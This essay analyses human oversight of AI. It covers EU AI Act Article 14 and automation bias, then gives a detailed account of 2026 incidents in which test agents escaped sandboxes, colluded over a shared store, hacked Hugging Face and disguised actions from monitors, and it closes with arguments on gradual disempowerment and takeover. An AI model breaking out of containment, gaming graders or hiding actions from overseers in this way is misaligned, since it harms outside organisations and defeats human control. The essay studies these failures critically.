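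Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it or override it, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The safeguards must match the system's risk, autonomy and context.

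The evidence supports some of the duties in Article 14 better than others. A way to stop the system safely is valuable, but it should work automatically for fast failures, and Article 14 mainly provides for a person to intervene. Overseers need the power to override the system, but participants in the experiments often used that power on the wrong cases. Awareness of bias is probably the weakest safeguard, since complacency affects even trained experts, and paying people for accuracy only partly reduced their deference to bad advice. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply all the required features without anyone knowing whether oversight works.

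For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer accepted 61% of wrong suggestions, as participants did in the experiment on low-confidence questions, two reviewers working independently would both accept 37% of them. The figure would probably be higher if the second reviewer knew that the first had agreed, because their judgments would no longer be independent.

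Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility by blaming the person who signed off. Green proposes relying mainly on institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show empirical evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

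This uses human judgement to solve problems without time pressure, which is where Bainbridge thought it was strongest. It would be slow, and an approval could soon be out of date if the developer updates the system every few weeks. But the evidence it requires can be obtained. Airports already test their security staff by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens and recording how many they spot. A bank or an agency could similarly plant known errors among an AI system's decisions and measure how many its reviewers catch. Planted errors would also give reviewers practice at finding faults, but only the kinds that people already know how to plant.

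## What incidents with AI agents in 2026 show

In 2026 several developers discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. Nobody had planted these faults. Each case tested a control structure, because somebody was in charge of the agents, could see part of what they were doing and had the means to stop them. The best documented case is a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

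### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, and the other was an experimental model for internal research. Both ran as agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

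The agents did share one service, a store from which they installed software. They used it to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

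The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that the company had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages in the shared store and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this, and research continued |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store and scanned the internal network | A security alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
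| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the intruders |
| 16–21 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th; an alert on the 19th led OpenAI to its own agents on the 20th, and it went public on the 21st |

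OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests at any point. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board. But more than a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or why it mattered. Senator Josh Hawley later called it reckless that testing continued after the behaviour was discovered (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

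Hugging Face was the first to act against the attack, although it had no authority over the agents. It contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July because their runs ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the break-in began and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Less than three hours later, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

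### Why the agents did it

Many of the exercises probably had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success, but they believed the grading system would read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained by cheating.

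Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the code.

The agents also built a rough hierarchy. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received tasks from it, either directly or through other agents. This agent also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little working time left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but help the other agents.

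A human conspiracy of this size would probably have leaked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused and called another's behaviour malicious, according to a passage that a commenter quoted under the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. Its refusal did not alert anyone at OpenAI.

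Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which agents got round the limits of their training environment to obtain an answer, and the training process rewarded them because the answer was right, regardless of how they had got it. Such probing became more common during one training run.

### Human error and the capability gap

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and blamed people for the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and called it the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer had faced the same problem. No court has ruled on the case.

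Much of the evidence supports Bonta. OpenAI gave many agents the same password to the shared store, assigned them impossible tasks, and let the run continue after the June alert. It could have avoided all of this without cleverer supervisors.

The events after 5 July are harder to explain as carelessness. OpenAI removed the shared password, blocked the weak points it had found and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet through a weakness nobody had known about. The agents could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them, but people could still have shut the agents down.

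The agents also communicated too much for humans to supervise. They produced the 70,000 messages and files in five days, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 24 eight-hour days to get through them.

Anthropic's cases look more like human error. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. If a test accidentally connects an agent to real systems, the agent can do harm while following its instructions exactly, so these cases are weaker evidence that the models had become too capable for their supervisors to control. Even so, about three months passed between the earliest case and the disclosure. Meta has also found that its systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

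The Australian government also waited months to learn of an intrusion. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. The access was discovered in August, and the government heard about it in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that California's complaint alleges OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that June. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but an organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to find and disclose it.

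The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour in its cyber tests. The report covers 122 runs. Wijk and colleagues cite it when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. One company's culture therefore can't fully explain the behaviour.

### What it cost to stop

OpenAI could still switch its agents off. It ended the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, had shut down all the work it knew of with that family of models by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. A controller can completely shut down a system that is easy to copy only if it knows where all the copies are.

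In August OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

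OpenAI's longest halt to frontier training that autumn began after an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at observing its agents but not at correcting them. Its August plan expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Such agents can act in much less than two hours. In July, they had posted Hugging Face's credentials on their board 26 minutes after first extracting them.

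OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its new defences, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as an "offline world". OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement does not rule out routes that would take agents more effort to exploit.

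METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

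These pauses show that a developer can still act on its authority, at least for days or weeks and after something has gone wrong. Shelving the release was probably OpenAI's biggest sacrifice, since it gave up a planned product while its rivals were still launching theirs. Switching off the main model in the Hugging Face attack was less disruptive, because only a few of OpenAI's researchers used it. The company has not had to decide whether to switch off a system that hospitals or banks need to operate.

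Outside authorities have had less effect so far. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used in six days. The court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from misconduct. An injunction against unsafe testing would probably matter more than the penalties or the surrendered profits.

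### Reading the models' reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have another model scan this text for signs of trouble. Until July, OpenAI mainly monitored employees' use of agents for coding rather than research runs. According to KPBS, the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important.

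OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this attack, so catching it in hindsight is an easy test. The June alert also shows that a warning can reach the right people and still have no effect.

OpenAI has since said that the reasoning of its newest model has become harder to monitor. A supervisor who cannot follow an agent's reasoning loses the chance to see its plan before it acts, along with most of the evidence about its motive. Hugging Face's investigators, who reconstructed about 17,600 actions, thought the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents were more interested in the grader. The two motives call for different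 remedies, since hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' interest in the grader.

The supervisor would then have to rely on records of actions, which the agents were learning to falsify. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised actions as something else, though all of these actions were apparently small tests. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the grader to read it, and an agent that did expect this might be less candid.

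Even when people can follow an agent's reasoning, reading it takes time. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out. Using the model this way was a form of nested oversight, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

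### Weighing the cases

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 earlier studies of AI systems in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026). The studies tested for eight properties that could lead to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend). Three raters judged whether each study really measured the property, covered all of it, and had results likely to hold outside the experiment.

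The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties received the same grade. The evidence on situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against plausibility, and the two studies of autonomous replication contradicted each other. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use.

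The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it lacks the kind of evidence that the 2026 incidents provide. The agents in these incidents were working in real infrastructure, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to leave their sandboxes. The incidents make reward hacking hard to doubt. The evidence for strategic deception is more mixed, because the agents tried to fool an automated grader but made few attempts to mislead human reviewers. The Hugging Face case is, if anything, evidence against self-preservation, since some agents sacrificed their own runs for the group.

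Uuk and colleagues also describe a severity scale from other researchers, which runs from minor deviations, through serious harm that people can still stop, to serious harm that they can't. The Hugging Face attack belongs towards the lower end, because people stopped it within days and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the cyber exercises.

It is also unclear how far the July case resembles ordinary use. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the exercises. If agents had attacked infrastructure in one run in ten before, a 100-fold reduction would still leave a thousand attacks in every million runs.

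Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many runs there were. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those cases public. Eighty failures would be alarming in 10,000 runs but might be a rare fault in 10 million. The total is roughly known for the July tests, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The 1,200 on the board were therefore a small minority, though most of them had impossible tasks. The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look for them. By late October, OpenAI's review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations.

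Most of the evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, agreed the seven questions they would answer, and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. The investigators took no payment, received more data when they asked for it, and stand by their conclusions. They also say that their wish not to deter other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

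METR has proposed broader investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that these could take weeks or months. The commenter on LessWrong wanted AI companies to give investigators, by law if necessary, the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American transport accidents.

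The agents were faster than their developers and found software flaws that people had missed, but they were not better at everything. They attacked a company to learn about a check that apparently did not exist, and by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the grader. Several crashed their own runs while experimenting. They also planned very little around the people who might be watching. Agents with more strategic skill might have stayed hidden for longer, and these reports include only cases that someone discovered.

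## How delegation could move power away from humanity

In most of the 2026 incidents, AI agents took access that nobody had meant to give them. People may also give control away, one task at a time, because a machine does each task better or more cheaply. Even if each of these decisions is right on its own, together they could leave humanity with little say over its future.

### The argument from inferiority

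AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI, gives a short version of this worry in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024). "X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The example is self-driving cars. Once they drive better than people do, human drivers may become a disadvantage and then a rarity, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. The argument has five steps, which are different kinds of claims.

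| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI becomes much better than people at making decisions | Empirical, a forecast | Progress stalls well short of this |
| 2. Most decisions go to AI wherever competence matters | Empirical, about how people and organisations behave | Organisations keep decisions that machines would make better |
| 3. AI can often take decisions that nobody gave it | Empirical, about systems and safeguards | Barriers hold even against very capable systems |
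| 4. If AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future | Partly a matter of what "control" means | People steer events through the few decisions they keep |
| 5. If people lose control, the future is bad by human values | Partly moral, partly empirical | AI pursues what people value without supervision |

The first step doesn't require machines to think better than people. AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if they are only cheaper or faster. Bales adds in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems might eventually outnumber people, once phones, televisions and cars contain them.

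The attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports the third step, at least for digital systems with weak barriers. But the argument doesn't need that step, because people might voluntarily hand over enough of their decisions.

The fourth step looks weakest. AI Impacts itself gives the main counterargument, which is that people already own software far better than they are at many things, and it doesn't seem to have disempowered them, even though it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. Ashby's thermostat makes thousands of choices a year, but whoever sets its target temperature has more control, so the number of decisions a system makes is a poor measure of its control.

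Defending the fourth step requires showing that people would also hand over the setting of goals and the checking of results, or that they couldn't take decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may still have effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people lose both their influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way of getting it back.

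Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult he already trusts, so he can't tell an honest applicant from a crook who interviews well. Hanson's twelve-year-old monarch is in a similar position but has subjects who can punish a bad minister, while the heir has nobody who can punish a bad manager.

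### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, whose scenario Hanson was answering, had written in 2014 that people would find it hard to control a world in which machines did nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. His *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) described two ways this could go wrong.

The first starts from the fact that machine learning is good at pursuing goals people can measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it. An adviser who wants satisfied clients can solve their problems or just make them believe the problems are solved. Today people limit the damage by noticing when a figure improves but the thing they care about doesn't. Christiano expected machines to get better at improving the figures much faster than people got better at noticing. Society would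 grow richer for a time and would patch each problem it found with a new measure. People would lose control gradually, as their attempts to change course worked less and less well.

In the second failure, some systems acquire a drive for influence during training. Such a system behaves well as long as good behaviour brings it more responsibility, so ordinary testing rewards it. Christiano thought the breakdown might come during a crisis such as a war or natural disaster, when many automated systems could fail together and people could no longer manage without them.

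Detecting the two failures requires different evidence. Searching for hidden motives might reveal the second but not the first, in which the systems hide nothing and each does what its designers rewarded.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The argument does not require AI systems to seek influence. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that disputes the paper's starting conditions, describes it as expanding on Christiano's prediction.

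Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do because people influence them in two ways. People steer these systems openly when they vote, buy things or complain. They also steer them without trying to, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. An army that starves its soldiers can't fight, and an official who thinks an order is monstrous may not carry it out. If AI does the work, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first kind weakens.

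Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because wage earners are their customers. If machines do the work for less, wages become a smaller part of income. Firms then have more reason to serve whoever receives the rest.

Culture depends on people to invent ideas, pass them on and live by them. A belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to die out with them. An AI system can write songs, sermons and political slogans without having to live by them, so beliefs that harm people could spread further than before.

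States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that democracy resulted from competition more than from moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power had better armies and more productive economies. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A state that collected its taxes from a few AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens much less.

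History only partly supports the idea that people are treated well when they are needed and badly when they are not. Plantation owners needed their slaves and treated them terribly, so being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work. Many democracies also treat pensioners fairly well without needing their labour, though pensioners vote and have working relatives. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. Many of these are autocracies, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. People who secure their rights while they are needed may therefore keep them long afterwards, although Norway still needs its citizens for almost everything except its oil income.

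### How one failure spreads to the others

People usually correct one of these systems by using another. Voters make the state regulate firms, and newspapers and churches put pressure on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread damage from one system to the others. If AI companies earn most of a country's income, they can pay for lobbying and for much of what people read and watch. A government that depends on their taxes has little reason to restrain them. If the culture treats handing over decisions as progress, fewer voters object. Rost's point about checks that fail together applies here too, since correcting one system depends on the others still working.

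Humanity could lose power even if every AI system were aligned with its owner. Suppose a tax office tells its system to raise revenue, a manufacturer tells its system to cut labour costs, and a broadcaster tells its system to hold an audience. All three systems could obey perfectly and still reduce people's influence over society, because nobody has asked them to preserve it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think it could end in human extinction, because other uses would compete for the many resources needed to keep people alive. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further. It calls disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and says humans would be unlikely to survive for long. The prediction that humans would die out needs much more support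 than the claim that they would lose influence. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such a chain needs its own argument. An AI economy rich enough to replace all human labour could feed humanity with a tiny fraction of its income.

### A ministry hands over its decisions

A hypothetical example shows how delegation could become hard to reverse. A ministry decides a million disability benefit claims a year. Each caseworker decides 500, so the ministry employs 2,000. Training takes a year, and an experienced caseworker can train four new ones at a time, so the staff can grow fivefold each year.

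| Stage | What AI does | Caseworkers left | Who could still reverse it | Time to rebuild the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a decision on each claim | 1,000 | A caseworker in a single case, the head of the ministry in all of them | 1 year |
| Decisions | Decides every claim, and people hear the 5% that go to appeal | 100 | Appeal staff in a single case, the minister in all of them if she finds the money | 2 years |
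| Checking | A second system hears the appeals and audits the first | 10 | The minister or parliament, if someone outside shows them that something is wrong | 4 years |

At the advice stage, the ministry could switch the system off tomorrow. Its 1,000 caseworkers would get through half the claims, which would be painful but bearable for a year. Automation complacency may already have set in, though, so the caseworkers may be deciding less than it appears. At the second stage, switching the system off would leave about 950,000 claims undecided after a year, even if the remaining staff spent no time training new people. The ministry could avoid this backlog by keeping the system running while it trained replacements, unless it was switching the system off because it no longer trusted the system's decisions.

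The third stage also weakens the reasons to reverse anything. Claimants who unfairly lose their benefit will complain, but the second system reviews the complaints and reports how many had merit. Claimants who receive too much won't complain at all. The minister has kept her formal authority, but real authority has moved to the two systems. She may then ask them which benefit rules to change, since nobody else has as much information about the cases, and this would give the systems influence over the goals as well as the results.

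Competition makes each stage of delegation harder to refuse. Even the ministry, which has no rivals, would find it hard to reverse course because the finance minister has already spent the salaries it saved. A private firm has even less freedom to refuse. Suppose two insurers each charge $100 for a policy that costs them $95, including $4 to have people check the AI's decisions. If one insurer drops the checks and cuts its price to $96, it still earns $5 a policy. The other has to match the price and earns only $1 if it keeps checking. A regulator could remove the problem by requiring both to keep the checks, unless customers could buy from insurers abroad that were exempt from the rule.

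Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the idea of gradual disempowerment, but his account of lock-in supports this part of it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) explains that sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others can make a choice hard to reverse, even if the alternative was just as good. For example, the width of railway tracks is hard to change once they are laid, because every train has to change too. Britain settled its track width by an act of parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty widths before its civil war, and the Union's victory did much to decide which one prevailed.

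### How much people have handed over so far

The second step of the argument is the prediction that people will delegate decisions to AI. Most of the available data instead measure how much work AI does. An engineer who writes a program to her manager's specification does the work and makes many small decisions, but the manager still decides what she builds and whether the company uses it.

Since early 2025, Anthropic has tried to separate augmentation, in which people and its Claude models work together, from automation, in which Claude performs the task directly. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported the company's finding that 57% of Claude use was augmentation and 43% was automation. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the difference between fully delegating a task and working through it back and forth with AI "subtle and emerging". A January report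 by Anthropic (2026) scored how much autonomy users gave Claude separately from how complex the task was. Claude itself produced these scores by answering questions about anonymised transcripts. The scores describe single conversations, so they can't show whether a firm has changed who is entitled to decide.

AI now writes most of the code at some AI companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic sees a possible future in which AI largely automates AI development while people still set the direction of research. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 100,000. Each person would be the only human responsible for work that now takes a thousand people. If each of those thousand people's work raised one question a day, the person responsible would have about 29 seconds for each question in an eight-hour day. That person would set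 the direction but know very little about how the work was done.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic uses "leads" for a category of work, labelled AL4, that Claude does under human supervision, so the word doesn't imply a transfer of authority. The index comes closer to measuring delegation than the code figure does, because leading research involves more decisions than writing code to order. But it doesn't show who chooses the projects or how closely people supervise them. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and it sells the product being rated.

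Surveys of firms provide even less information about which decisions are delegated, because they count a firm whether its AI drafts letters or approves loans. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question.

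Better evidence comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes. Each approval is a decision, and people there had stopped making many more of them. But these decisions are small and usually reversible, and people at the company had chosen the policy that caused the increase in unreviewed changes. People still made the larger decisions in the record of 2026, such as OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a release. The second step therefore has good support for small decisions in software, but none of these figures shows boards, courts or ministries giving up large ones.

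A useful measure would follow the stages of the ministry, recording who sets the goal, who can overrule a decision, how often they do, and how long the organisation could run with the system switched off. The last is the easiest to test, because an organisation can switch the system off for a day and see what stops.

### Could handing over be good?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed objections, though he described it as rough notes from a couple of days' thought. One objection concerns the fifth step, the claim that the future will be bad if people lose control of it. He wrote that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned, more capable AI could be very good, and refusing could be a grave mistake. He compared keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

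In a reply under the post, Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, top officials end up approving whatever the systems propose, and no human has real power. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people.

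Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for a system that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that settles conflicts between those wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could lose their influence even if every system met that standard. He accepts that the danger would go away if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection. Davidson said that even under Kulveit's definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

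Davidson's case for handing over decisions is strongest when people can reverse the handover. A parent may let a good school decide what her child learns because she can move the child if the school does badly. The ministry in its third stage cannot reverse its handover for four years. That wouldn't matter if people were certain that the system was aligned, but the experiments with weak supervisors give them little reason to be certain about a system more capable than they are.

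### Power in a few human hands

Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. If machines do all the work, wages disappear and all income goes to the people who own capital, who can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push these down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of capital owners, executives and officials. He guessed that this, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, was ten times as likely as all humans losing power after developers had solved the technical problem of alignment.

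The effect could be strong even if AI systems own nothing and never disobey. Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of national income and capital income the other 40. The poorer half of the population earns a third of the wages and owns 3% of the capital, so it receives about 21 units. If all income becomes capital income and nobody's ownership changes, that half receives 3. The economy would have to grow about sevenfold to make these people as well off as before, and they would still have only a seventh of their former share of whatever influence money buys.

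Kulveit replied that ownership may protect even the owners less than Davidson thinks. Holding a fair share of an economy that technology is rapidly transforming is difficult, because the most valuable new companies may not be open to ordinary investors. Property rights and taxes also depend on the state. Davidson pointed out that this is already true, but a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, unlike someone who lives only on investments. Kulveit added that people may not control money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it.

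Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere. The commenter thought culture had also played some part, because the wittiest writers were mostly commoners, and they sometimes persuaded the kings and aristocrats who read them.

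The disempowerment of all humans and the concentration of power in a few people are hard to tell apart in their early stages, because most people lose influence either way. The difference is whether a few keep theirs. Wider ownership of capital and enforceable limits on what a government may automate would help against both. The remedies differ most on whom AI should obey. Giving leaders firmer personal control over AI systems might prevent the disempowerment of all humans, but it would make the concentration of power worse.

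### Would honest advisers warn people?

If developers solved alignment, leaders could ask truthful and extremely capable AI advisers where their policies would lead. Davidson therefore finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies could lose power without noticing. There are only a few dozen of them, they would want to know if they were losing power, and they could make agreements with each other.

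A warning is enough when the danger comes from ignorance, but the insurer that drops its checks already knows what it is doing. An honest adviser would confirm that dropping them is in its interest as long as its rival might do the same. To keep their checks, the two insurers need an agreement that each can trust.

Davidson expects such agreements because leaders would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that each of two countries gains 3 a year if both hold back and 1 a year if both race, while a country that races alone gains 5 that year. If either breaks the agreement, both race every year after that. Keeping the agreement is better for a leader who cares at least half as much about next year as about this one, because breaking it gains her country 2 this year but loses it 2 in every later year. That condition is not demanding, but it assumes there is a later year in which to retaliate.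 A country that believed one year's lead would decide the contest permanently would have no reason to hold back.

Davidson made the strongest case he could against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete to please customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and the companies stop offering frank advice on some subjects because it makes them look bad. Countries also can't check each other's AI systems. One country's AI would have to inspect the other's code and training data, and the other country refuses because nobody has verified the inspecting AI. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely on such a scale. He thought that AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects, and that the companies'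 employees would want honest models for their own use.

He also suggested dealing with most of the problem only when it appears, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. Waiting works for harms that people notice while they can still act. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels, whose harm became clear only after societies had come to depend on them. In the ministry, acting is easiest at the first stage, when there is the least evidence that anything is wrong.

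### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička himself criticises accounts like Kulveit's for leaving out how people would react. He argues that the feedback in these accounts only makes things worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects opposition because earlier technologies provoked it. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI threatens today include highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He imagines one political bloc of people whose living depends on AI and another of people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

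He also thinks that if enough people believe machines will soon surpass them, their fear may change laws and investment so much that the machines arrive later, in a different form, or never. He calls this a "social singularity". The pauses and lawsuits of 2026 could be a mild early form of it, though they followed actual break-ins as well as predictions.

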